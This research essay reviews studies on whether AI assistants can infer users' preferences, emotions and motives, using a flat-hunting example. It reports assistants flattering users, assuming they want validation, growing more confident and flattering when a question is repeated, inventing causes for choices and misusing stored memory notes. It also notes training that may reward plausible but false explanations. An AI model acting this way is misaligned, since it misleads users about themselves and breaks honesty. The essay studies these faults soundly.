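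The observers still did worse. Their reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at about 0.63 on average for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers. Choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to get the whole method right. Nisbett and Wilson had proposed this comparison as the test of real awareness, and in their study of the job applicant, outsiders had done about as well as the people who made the judgments.

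The choosers' advantage may have come partly from general knowledge about themselves rather than introspection. Someone from Manhattan, for example, might know that they are unusually willing to give up space for location, and infer their weights from that. If so, observers from similar backgrounds and choosers with more experience of renting homes should have done better, but neither group did. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible explanation but don't consider the question settled.

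### An assistant is an observer too

An assistant reading the flat-hunter's notes is in much the same position as those observers. If the user says rent hardly mattered and the assistant has a vague impression that it did, the observer results suggest the user is more likely to be right.

The comparison doesn't hold when the assistant can calculate. Morris and colleagues fitted the weights to the same choices that the observers watched, so an observer able to run their program would have scored perfectly. The observers had enough information but couldn't work out the weights by eye. An assistant that can run code could calculate them, but it will rarely have a hundred choices between systematically varied options. The flat-hunter, for example, provided only eight viewings.

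An assistant can also seem to understand a user by guessing what most people want. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. After the five rounds, a program that used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities with new evidence, correctly predicted about 81% of new choices. People in the assistant's role got 47% right, and eight models from 2024 and 2025 got between 37% and 58%.

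Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants. The result with real users is more relevant. When 500 people chose flights for themselves, the models did well almost immediately but didn't improve as they saw more choices. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to common preferences, such as wanting a cheaper flight. A recommendation can therefore suit a user even if the assistant has learned nothing about that user.

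Unlike the paid observers, an assistant can ask users about their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested how much asking helps by having people make 20 choices, either between films or between actions in moral dilemmas. After each choice, 594 of the participants saw three statements about what the choice suggested, for example that they liked action films. Some could keep or remove each statement, and others could change its strength on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

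These corrections made predictions of people's other choices more accurate in three of the four groups, by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points. The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, which is the usual situation in a chat. In the fourth group, people kept or removed statements about films. Their corrections didn't improve the predictions, but they still clearly preferred the corrected description of their tastes. So a user's agreement is useful evidence, but people can also prefer a description that predicts their choices no better.

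A system can predict a person's choice accurately without explaining it. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it require different evidence. For example, a system could correctly predict that the flat-hunter will like the next bright flat and then make up a plausible reason. It would pass any test that checked only whether the prediction was right and the reason plausible.

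Wang recommends stating exactly what the explanation is about, then looking for evidence that would distinguish it from a story that merely sounds plausible. If the claim is that light matters more than ceilings, the assistant could ask about a dark flat with high ceilings. The childhood explanation predicts nothing about the next flat that a simple liking for old buildings wouldn't also predict.

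### What people say they want from AI, and what they reward

Morris and colleagues asked people about choices they had just made, using the same attribute names as the tables. People often describe their preferences more loosely, such as when they tell an assistant that they value "factual" answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined how such statements relate to what people reward.

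The study used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first said how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models, with up to four models answering the same prompt. Chen and colleagues checked whether people who said a quality mattered more to them also rewarded it more in their ratings.

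The answer depended on how the researchers measured each quality. They first used simple features of the text, such as the number of figures and capitalised words as a stand-in for factual content. On average, people's priorities made no detectable difference to how much they rewarded these features. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others found strong on it. The effect was only about one point on a 100-point scale for typical differences. It disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with a different quality, as expected if people's priorities were specific.

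The first result is poor evidence that people don't know what they value. The number of figures and capitals in a response had almost no relation to how factual people found it, so it was probably a poor measure. The second measure also has weaknesses, because it averages many people's impressions, and models that did well on one quality usually did well on the others.

Response length affected ratings more than any of the measured stand-ins did, although the survey hadn't asked about it. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer received ratings about 5.6 points higher. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual. Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may therefore be describing their impression correctly without realising that length contributed to it.

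More concrete statements better predicted how much weight people gave length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, while their priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict this. Similarly, an assistant could probably learn more about how much light matters to the flat-hunter from "I can't live with a dark kitchen" than from "I care about character".

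Knowing more about a person barely helped predict which answer they would prefer. A model based on everyone's ratings picked the preferred answer in 65.8% of pairs. The most useful personal information added 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a better general model added 1.11. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, but half had held six conversations or fewer, too few to estimate their individual preferences reliably.

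### An attribute in plain view

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) reports that people misjudged how much an easily visible attribute influenced their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of imaginary emails and picked the one they would rather have AI draft. The emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. When people ranked these four attributes afterwards, they put urgency first on average, but effort predicted which emails they had picked and urgency didn't.

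Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences, because urgency and effort were almost tied in the rankings, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. An average effect of zero can also hide opposite effects that cancel out. People seemed keener on help with routine urgent emails than with unusual ones, though the study was too small to establish this. Predictions based on people's stated rankings were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on weights inferred from their choices.

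Urgency appeared in 20% of the reasons people wrote while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. People may have relied on a general theory that urgent emails are the ones that need help, but each reflection also covered nearly three times as many themes, so almost any theme would have come up more often.

### Reconciling accurate reports with false reasons

People who can accurately report how much a kitchen matters in their choice of home can still miss how a pair of stockings' position on a table affects their choice of stockings, possibly because they tend to report well on visible attributes they have weighed and badly on influences they had no reason to notice. In the home studies, each attribute had a label, and people compared the same nine attributes a hundred times. Shoppers looking for the best stockings had no reason to treat position as a feature of the stockings.

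This is an interpretation, because none of these experiments measured both kinds of influence on the same person's choices. The difference might instead come from the instruction to pay attention, or from practice, since people made a hundred choices rather than one. Morris and colleagues suggest a study that would help test this. Researchers could add a subtle visual cue, which can change how people choose, and see whether people report its effect. If the interpretation is right, people should still report accurately how much the kitchen influenced their choices but miss the effect of the cue.

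This interpretation gives us some reason to believe the flat-hunter's claim that "the rent hardly mattered" and to doubt the claim that "it made no difference that I saw the old flats on sunny mornings". The user compared rents but had no reason to track how the weather affected their marks.

The job-applicant study fits this interpretation less well. Spilled coffee is hard to miss, yet readers were wrong about how such details had affected their liking for the applicant. They may have noticed the coffee without weighing it, since each reader judged only one applicant and didn't have to trade off a spill against good grades. But if researchers treat an attribute as weighed only when people report its effect correctly, no result could count against the interpretation. Researchers would have to establish beforehand what people were weighing, perhaps by recording which rows of a table they looked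 at.

The interpretation doesn't explain why most people misreported at least one shortcut, even though they had been paying attention to how they chose. It also doesn't explain why people with the same table and instructions differed so much in accuracy. Morris and colleagues suggest that some may have paid more attention to their own thinking as they chose, but they didn't measure this, and some of the variation may be noise. The swapped faces are a separate puzzle, because people overlooked a change in the outcome of their choice, which is different from misjudging a weight. A user who asks why they dread a visit may not have compared any options, so there may be no weights to report.

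## How well an assistant can read a user's feelings and motives

Suppose the flat-hunter writes after the last viewing, "Number 8 was dark again. Back to the listings, I suppose." An assistant could draw several conclusions about the user from the chat, and some need much more evidence than others.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the chat contains |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | The user gave viewing 8 a mark of 4. | The mark itself |
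| Current feeling | The user is discouraged. | "Again", "I suppose" and a low mark |
| Lasting trait | The user is a perfectionist. | A few weeks of messages, all about flats |
| Cause of a preference | The user prefers old buildings because new ones feel unsafe. | Eight marks that fit this explanation and many others |

The assistant can check the mark by rereading the notes. Discouragement is its interpretation of a few words, though the user could immediately confirm or deny it. Perfectionism would presumably also show at work and with friends, which the chat doesn't cover. Even a complete record of the user's marks wouldn't establish the cause.

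This ranks the claims by how much the assistant has to add to the text, but it has exceptions. A user who writes "I'm furious" has stated the feeling, so the assistant doesn't have to infer it. An outgoing personality may also be easier to spot than mild disappointment.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, use "inference" only for conclusions that go beyond what the user stated. In their example, a woman asking for help with a sick-leave note says that she woke up with a fever again and can still send her client some work that night. Concluding that she feels under pressure at work or has a continuing health problem is an inference, even if it seems natural.

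### Feelings in written posts

Researchers who study emotion in text usually have outsiders label it, then treat those labels as correct. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked the writers themselves. 123 American social media users uploaded a total of 729 of their own posts from the past year. For each post, they ticked every emotion they believed it expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral".

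Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. The newest date from 2024.

Li and colleagues scored the readers with F1, which combines precision (the share of a reader's labels that the author had also chosen) and recall (the share of the author's labels that the reader found).

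F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an author ticked love, excitement and optimism, and a reader ticked love and joy, the reader's precision would be 1/2, recall 1/3 and F1 0.4. A perfect reader would score 1. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores calculated for each emotion across all the posts, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy.

| Readers | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
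|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models found more of the authors' emotions than people did, but the emotions they named were no more likely to be right. Averaged across the emotions, about six in ten of the models' labels were ones the author hadn't chosen. For an assistant that tells users what they feel, wrong labels are more worrying than missed emotions, because each one tells a user something false about their own feelings.

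The scores probably understate how well the readers understood the posts. Many of the categories overlap, but a reader who chose "joy" when the author had chosen "excitement" got no credit. Some of the authors' labels looked careless, and nobody could check them. Sometimes months after writing a post, authors also reported what it expressed, which may differ from what they felt at the time.

Readers did best when the author had named or nearly named the emotion. Posts that everyone read correctly contained words like "happy" or "thank you". They misread "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Other misread posts were replies from Reddit discussions, shown without the rest of the conversation. In some cases the author had ticked "neutral" although the language seemed emotional. Telling the models the author's age, gender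 and race barely helped.

If a user said "I loved number 7" after viewing a house, an assistant could easily tell how they felt. "Number 7 has a bay window" is harder to read, because the user might be expressing the same delight or might equally be recording a feature of the house.

### How people feel and how they sound

A person's voice reveals more than their writing, but it can also mislead. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models could predict people's ratings of their own feelings from recordings or transcripts. In one set of recordings, people spoke for about two minutes and then immediately rated how negative or positive and how calm or excited they felt.

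The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient. It is 1 when predictions match the ratings exactly and about 0 when the two are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when predictions are consistently too high or too low.

Most of the models scored between 0.26 and 0.34 at predicting how positive people felt. The best score for predicting how excited they felt was 0.13. One audio-based model's ratings of excitement matched those of outside listeners fairly well (0.48) but barely matched the speakers' own ratings (0.03). It had learned how excited people sound to others, which was almost no guide to how excited they felt.

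Human listeners had the same trouble. Their ratings agreed with the speakers' own at 0.35 for positive feeling and not at all for excitement. The models may therefore have done nearly as well as the recordings allow.

Actors agreed more with outside listeners in a second collection, in which they rated their feelings after watching recordings of their own scenes. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing probably explains the higher agreement. Someone watching a recording of themselves can use the same cues as everyone else. A flat-hunter who rereads old messages to work out how they felt about viewing 7 is doing much the same, so an assistant that agrees with them may do so only because it is reading the same words.

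The models did much better when the subject mattered to the speaker. The researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, grade each monologue from 1 to 5 for personal significance. Its predictions of how positive people felt reached 0.8 on monologues with the top grade and were near zero on those with the lowest grades. This is encouraging, because people who ask an assistant about their feelings usually care about the subject. But the same model graded the monologues and predicted the feelings, so it may have given top grades to those with the plainest wording. There were also only 273 monologues, so it may have given some grades to only a few.

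The language models in this study, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-32B, are small open models from 2025, so neither study shows how a leading assistant would score today. A stronger model should infer more from the same words, and a long chat provides more context than a single post. But even a stronger model couldn't tell from Toki's introduction alone whether the author felt optimism or relief.

### Traits and habits in chat histories

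Assistants with access to past conversations have more evidence about the user. Monteiro and colleagues built a system that read up to 100 of a person's recent ChatGPT conversations, taking at most four messages from each. GPT-4.1 Mini extracted facts from the messages, and GPT-5.1 used them to infer the person's identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals.

Eighteen regular ChatGPT users then rated a total of 215 conclusions about themselves. Each person chose about half of their conclusions because those stood out, and the system added others that it had scored as especially sensitive. Participants rated 166 (77%) as accurate, 15 as neither accurate nor inaccurate, and 34 (16%) as inaccurate.

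The 77% isn't directly comparable with the models' much lower score on social media posts, because the two tests are very different. In Li's study, people labelled their own posts without seeing anyone else's answer, so a reader had to arrive at the same emotions independently. Monteiro's participants only judged whether a finished statement was right. It's easy to agree that you plan carefully or value independence, and nobody checked the ratings against how participants behaved. The 77% also covers only a selection of striking and sensitive conclusions, not everything the system inferred.

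The errors are more informative than the average. One participant objected, "I only asked you one time," after the system treated a single request as a habit. Another had pasted in the description of a job they were applying for, and the system took a detail of the job as a fact about the applicant. It gave a third participant someone else's name. It described a student who had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business" as interested in acting. The system also misread class assignments as research interests and attributed to the account's owner messages that someone else had written.

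In most of these cases, the words were in the chat, but the system misunderstood why they were there. The flat-hunter might similarly paste in an estate agent's listing that describes viewing 4 as "ideal for a growing family". If the assistant stores this as the user's plan to have children, it may later use it to explain their preference for old buildings. The explanation would seem to be based on evidence, and the user would have no reason to suspect that it came from an advertisement.

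A commercial assistant might avoid some of these mistakes because it could read whole conversations instead of four messages. Monteiro and colleagues say they can't tell whether commercial assistants would draw the same conclusions.

An assistant can also ask about someone's personality directly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* that researchers had GPT-4 hold open-ended personality interviews, and its assessments correlated with standard measures at up to 0.44. Even the best of its assessments therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the differences between people. They conclude that language models can't yet replace validated tests.

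The wording of a question can change what a model reports about a person. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) describes an experiment in which models gave their impressions of a prompt's writer. The researchers had generated the prompts to suggest a writer who was, for example, warm or cold, competent or incompetent. When asked about the user they were talking to, the models did little better than chance, because they nearly always described the user as warm and competent. They did better when asked about "the author of the following text", and one of them, Llama-3.1 8B, was right about warmth up to 80% of the time. These are small, older models, but the result suggests that a model's pleasant description of its user may be partly politeness.

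### Predicting choices without finding their cause

Researchers need choices whose cause they already know to test whether a system can find the cause of a choice. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict and explain how people gamble. They created choices with known causes as a check on this main experiment.

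The study used a dataset of more than 14,000 pairs of options and the share of people who chose each option. In one pair, the choice was between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The gamble's expected value, the average payout over many plays, is 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $31.70. Someone who takes the $27 gives up $4.70 on average for certainty.

For each pair, the model, a small one called Qwen-2.5-7B, wrote out its reasoning and then predicted what share of people would choose the second option, B. The researchers rewarded it for accuracy:

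reward = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|

If the model predicted 60% when 71% of people had chosen B, it earned 0.89. It also earned a small bonus for formatting its answer correctly, but nothing for giving a true explanation.

Training cut the model's typical error from about 26 percentage points to about 12. Two versions trained to give only the numbers, without reasoning, predicted people's choices just as well. But the reasoning did affect the trained model's predictions. When Zhu and colleagues gave that reasoning to the untrained model, its error fell to about 15 points. This shows how the model reached its predictions, but people may have chosen for other reasons.

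The researchers then replaced the human choices with synthetic ones that followed a known rule. In one set, every choice was the option with the higher expected value. The model's explanations correctly came to focus on expected value, but risk aversion was still the second most common idea in them, even though nothing in the data reflected a dislike of risk. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model may have been responding to its instructions, which still asked it to act as a psychological theorist and estimate what people would choose.

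A second set of synthetic choices depended only on how many possible outcomes each option had. If one option had a single outcome and the other had two, two-thirds of the imaginary people chose the simpler one, whatever the sums of money or the odds. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, with a reward of about 0.97 out of 1. But complexity rose only from about the 16th to about the 6th most common idea in its explanations, behind several that had no influence on the choices.

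Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that the explanations adapt to the data. The explanations did shift in the right direction, and when the choices were random, the model produced gibberish instead of a confident theory. The ranking may also underrate the explanations, because another model sorted the ideas and could have counted "simplicity" separately from "complexity". Even so, anyone who judged the explanations by the accuracy of the predictions would have trusted them far too much.

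A larger model might have identified the rule more often. But a true explanation would still have received the same reward as a false one that led to the same prediction. The predictions were also about groups, and knowing why most people took a gamble doesn't tell us why a particular person did.

The flat-hunter's notes create the same problem. Suppose the user gave high marks because the viewings were on Saturday mornings, but the assistant attributed the marks to the light. Its predictions would stay correct as long as the agent showed bright flats on Saturdays. They would fail only when the user saw a bright flat after a bad day at work, and until then each correct prediction would seem to support the wrong cause.

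### When an outsider knows better

An assistant that disagrees with a user about the user's own feelings or motives may be right. Friends sometimes judge a person more accurately than the person does, and psychologists have studied when this happens.

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people know themselves best on traits that others can't easily see, such as anxiety, while others are better judges of traits that people badly want to have or lack, such as intelligence. To test this, 165 people rated themselves, and friends and strangers rated them. The participants also took an IQ test, joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, and gave a two-minute speech about their own bodies to stern-looking examiners. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), people judged their own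 anxiety best, while their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. Even strangers could judge how outgoing the participants were.

Vazire has since lost confidence in these findings. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) collects statements from psychologists who no longer trusted their own published work. In hers, Vazire says the 2010 paper reported only the analyses that made the contrast between self and others most striking, and that the theory came after the results. The theory could still be true, but the study is weak evidence for it.

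Studies of behaviour provide better evidence that outsiders can know people as well as or better than they know themselves. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl had people wear a small device that recorded sounds from their daily lives over four days. Close friends and relatives predicted how people behaved as accurately as the people themselves did, and each group often knew something the other had missed. Vazire and Mehl also describe earlier research in which spouses rated how well heart-failure patients could manage their illness. Those ratings helped predict who survived the next four years, even after researchers took the patients' own ratings into account.

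Other work supports the idea that people know their own inner lives better than others do. *Believing in one's abilities* describes a series of studies in which people usually knew more than others about their own ability to understand themselves and get on with other people. But others often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did, and for some abilities, neither the person nor anyone else was accurate.

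People can also misjudge how they come across. Sun and Vazire (2019), in *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?*, had 248 people wear a recorder for a week and rate themselves four times a day, then compared their ratings with those of observers who heard the recordings. People noticed when they were being more outgoing or conscientious than usual, but there was less evidence that they noticed changes in how agreeable they were. So when a user asked Claude whether their texts were clingy, an outsider may have been well placed to judge. Claude could read the texts, and clinginess depends partly on how a message reads.

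The childhood reply is a different kind of claim, that the flat-hunter is still looking for someone to take care of them. In a 2010 discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center, a contributor listed insecurity among the traits that strangers and even friends find hard to detect, and suggested that very close companions are probably the best judges. A spouse saw the flat-hunter's face in the hall at viewing 7 and remembers how they chose their last home. An assistant that sees only chats knows only what the user decided to type, so it is closer to a stranger in that respect.

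The assistant does have a complete record of those chats, which can reveal patterns the user has missed. One of Monteiro's participants said the system had found things they hadn't seen when reading their own chat logs. If the flat-hunter says "I've given the new buildings a fair chance" after asking a dozen questions about the old flats and one about the new, the assistant can reasonably point out the imbalance.

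But these studies of friends and strangers tested what people are like and how they behave, not why they prefer one thing to another. Morris's paid observers were worse at judging what influenced a choice than the people who made it.

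## How assistants produce explanations they cannot support

The childhood reply gave the flat-hunter a cause that appears nowhere in the chat. An assistant could arrive at such an answer in five steps:

1. The user asks "Why do I keep preferring the old buildings?", which takes for granted that there is a cause to name.
2. The model supplies a reason people commonly give for such preferences, such as the home they grew up in.
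3. A memory feature adds stored notes about the user, whether or not they bear on the question.
4. The model treats the question as a request for reassurance, which favours a warm and settled answer.
5. Training has already rewarded the kinds of answer people like, and people may like a complete story more than "your notes don't show the cause".

No experiment has followed a question through all five steps, and an assistant may invent an answer without going through them all. For example, an assistant with no stored notes could still bring up a childhood home. Researchers have tested parts of the sequence, mostly with other kinds of question. The evidence is strongest for the misuse of notes and the assumption about reassurance, and weakest for the borrowing of common reasons and the effect of training.

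### A question that takes the cause for granted

The flat-hunter assumes that they prefer old buildings and that something explains this. The marks only partly support the preference, since light accounts for more of the difference than age does. An assistant that immediately explains the cause accepts the user's description without checking it.

Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, point out that asking an assistant for a moral judgment also presupposes that it can give one, since people normally put questions to someone who can answer them. They had a model write 690 questions asking who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts, then put them to four models from 2024 and 2025. None of the models refused or said it was in no position to judge. Three usually offered perspectives without a verdict, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a verdict 65% of the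 time.

Answering those questions isn't necessarily a mistake, because a description of a quarrel may contain enough to judge it. But for *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) chose situations where the evidence couldn't settle the question. In one, a woman laughs all evening at everything the user says, then leaves without mentioning another meeting. Gemini replied that there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again". Three models each answered 24 such prompts, and only 9 of the 72 replies left the question open.

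That count depends on a strict standard. A reply that admitted uncertainty still failed if it recommended an action that made sense under only one reading of the situation. 63 replies gave advice of this kind, while only 29 settled on a single account of what had happened or what the other person meant. One researcher coded all the replies, which came from GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini in March 2025.

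Models also tend not to challenge false premises. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models failed to challenge false beliefs about cancer in users' questions. "Why do I" questions probably have a similar effect, but this is untested. One could test it by giving an assistant the same eight viewings with two questions, "Why do I prefer old buildings?" and "Do my marks show why I prefer old buildings?", and comparing the causes it names.

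### Common reasons in place of the user's own

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of explanations for why people like things. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this deliberately by prompting a model to list several reasons why someone might choose each of two options, such as a taste for satirical humour. In one version, the model also describes what kind of person would have each preference. The model can give reasons for both options before anyone has chosen, so its ability to produce a fitting reason is no evidence that the reason applies to a particular user.

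Two papers propose that models generally produce explanations this way. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model gives the explanation a human reasoner would probably choose. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) likens plausible but ungrounded model output to human confabulation, citing Nisbett and Wilson. On this view, the childhood reply draws on the same shared theories that people use to explain themselves. Such theories can be right, as those of the readers and outsiders about intelligence were in the job-applicant study. But a model relying on one would give the same answer to any user with the same preference.

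Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, collected 29 studies in which 2,073 people chose between designs, mostly for websites and apps, and answered questions about their choices. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 play the participants. GPT-4.1 picked the people's favourite design in 53% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 in 65%. The models' justifications lacked the depth and nuance of the people's, relied on generic properties and overpraised the designs.

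So the reasons a model supplies may not even be the ones people commonly give. They may be blander, such as "character" and "charm" where a real flat-hunter would mention the neighbour's piano. But these models were imitating participants, whereas an assistant advising a user can draw on that user's own words. It is therefore still a hypothesis that assistants borrow common reasons. Researchers could test it by comparing an assistant's explanations with those of strangers who know only the preference, much as Nisbett and Wilson compared readers with outsiders.

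### Notes that don't bear on the question

A memory feature gives an assistant more material for an explanation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about users who obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. About 96% of the notes were saved without a detectable request to remember anything. Just over half contained psychological information. Of those, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences, so nearly two in five of all the notes were about what someone wanted or liked.

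Most of the notes had support. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each note with the user's history. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user had written "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else.

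These ratings could be too harsh or too generous. GPT-4o couldn't see the files users had uploaded, so it may have marked down some accurate notes. But the history it used for comparison included earlier notes, so a mistaken note could have made a later one look well supported.

Even an accurate note can mislead if the assistant uses it in the wrong place. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested this with 1,700 questions for 20 imaginary users. They took long conversations from an existing dataset, treated one speaker as the user, and extracted that person's profile. A language model then wrote questions meant to tempt an assistant into misusing the profile. Six models each answered the questions without stored notes and with each of four memory systems.

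The results for GPT-4o-mini show the pattern. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Type of question | Number | Example | Score without notes | Scores with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the profile | 318 | A keen cook asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS | 100 | 38–78 |
| Only seems related | 100 | A software engineer asks how to entertain a six-year-old nephew | 100 | 37–59 |
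| Contains a false fact | 100 | An electric-car engineer says such cars never cause emissions | 81 | 38–44 |
| Invites agreement on values | 100 | Someone who prizes efficiency asks if strict automation is always best | 83 | 43–51 |
| Cites a false memory | 200 | Someone asks if the assistant remembers their year in Germany, which they never mentioned | 68 | 22–27 |
| Series on one interest | 882 | Someone asks several questions about working from home | 72 | 54–63 |

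For the last type, the score measures how much the answers vary. Adding a memory system lowered the overall score by 26% to 61% across all six models.

Hu and colleagues found two likely reasons. The memory systems passed notes to the model even when none had much to do with the question. The models then gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, adjusted for length. Attention here measures how heavily a model draws on each part of the text as it writes. High attention doesn't prove that a note changed the answer, but scores were lower with notes, so the notes did have an effect.

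The size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary use, because human reviewers kept only 1,700 of 4,289 candidate questions, those for which the answer with notes seemed inappropriate compared with the answer without them. The benchmark therefore consists of questions on which memory had already caused problems. It also used research memory systems and models from 2024 and 2025, and its questions weren't about why users preferred things.

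Still, the same fault could easily affect the answer given to the flat-hunter. Suppose the assistant has a note that says "User spent summers at grandmother's cottage". A search for notes about old buildings might well return it, and the assistant could then say the preference came from those summers. The note would be true, and the explanation would look better supported than the original reply about childhood, but nothing in the chat would connect the cottage with the marks.

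A simple instruction doesn't fully solve the problem. Reminding models to keep only the relevant notes, or having them summarise the notes first, improved scores by up to 20%. But the most helpful methods often made the models worse at using memory when they should, by up to 8.5% on a separate test.

### Assuming the user wants reassurance

Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm or agree with users at the expense of a genuine assessment. They suspected that it comes partly from wrong guesses about what users want, so they asked models for three possible descriptions of the user behind a message, with a probability for each. One message came from someone who felt left out because a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding. Llama-3.3 70B assigned a probability of 0.5 to the writer being hurt and seeking validation, 0.3 to their being confused and seeking an explanation,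 and 0.2 to their being angry and seeking empathy.

"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions of people asking for personal advice. For posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, the phrase appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For a broader sample of chatbot conversations, the descriptions were mostly about creative writing. Some descriptions of advice seekers went well beyond what the person had written. When a man asked how to stay friends with people whose lives had become very different from his, Gemini suggested that he "subconsciously feels his path is more exciting". Gemini had been told to speculate and gave this a probability of only 0.2.

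What a model says about a user on request may have no influence on how it normally answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for the assumptions in the numbers that two Llama models compute internally as they read a message. For each assumption, they fitted a weighted sum of these numbers that predicted how strongly a model would express it:

predicted score = v · h + b

Here h is the list of internal numbers, v is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers then changed the internal numbers while the model was writing its answer:

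new h = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support generally made the answers more validating, while strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information made them less validating.

This is good evidence that something closely tied to these assumptions affects the answers, although Cheng and colleagues accept that the weights may have picked up related features of the wording. Unexpectedly, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the answers vaguer and more hedged.

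None of this shows that assuming a need for reassurance leads a model to invent causes. "Lots of people love old buildings" reassures the flat-hunter without inventing a cause. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the link in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* They simulated 23,400 conversations in which recent models played both user and assistant. When they told the assistant to put the user's comfort first and go along with the user, the share of replies that attributed a mental state to the user rose by 11 percentage points. The increase was about 30 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash but no more than 4.5 for the other three models. Telling the assistant to encourage the user's independence also raised the share, by 6 points, so trying to please users isn't the only reason assistants attribute mental states to them.

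Users who repeat a question may get a more confident answer without adding any evidence. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 604 ambiguous social episodes and had a scripted user ask about each one four times. By the last reply, the models expressed more certainty, offered more support and leaned further towards interpretations that flattered the user. The last request asked for a clearer answer, which could explain some of the change, but the same request produced less certainty when it came first. Fong and colleagues suggest that models may respond to repeated questions as if they signalled dissatisfaction with uncertainty. The episodes concerned other people's behaviour, but a flat-hunter who writes "No, but why really?" three times could have the same effect.

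The assumption that users want reassurance is often reasonable. Cheng and colleagues asked people what kind of support they would expect for 50 posts about personal conflicts. People expected comfort or reassurance for 68% of the posts if the writer was asking other humans, and for 54% if the writer was asking an AI. With messages designed to hint at a wish for validation, the figures were 94% and 58%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models carry over the norms of human conversation, where people expect comfort more often, but people also expected comfort from an AI in more than half of these cases. The models' mistake may lie less in assuming that users want comfort than in treating that wish as permission to explain.

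### Rewarding the answers people like

AI companies train models partly on which answers people prefer. A person comparing the childhood reply with the reply about light could check the averages in the second, but not whether a childhood home had influenced the preference. If they chose the childhood reply because it sounded insightful, training would make similar replies more likely. Zhu and colleagues' gambling experiment had a related weakness, because it rewarded accurate predictions rather than true explanations.

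Some evidence suggests that people's preferences encourage sycophancy, though the effect may be weak. Yan and colleagues cite research in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic AI. But when Cheng and colleagues made models more or less sycophantic, they scored the answers with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, and the scores barely changed over most of the range and fell by about 10% at most. This reward model's scores therefore did little to reward or penalize sycophancy.

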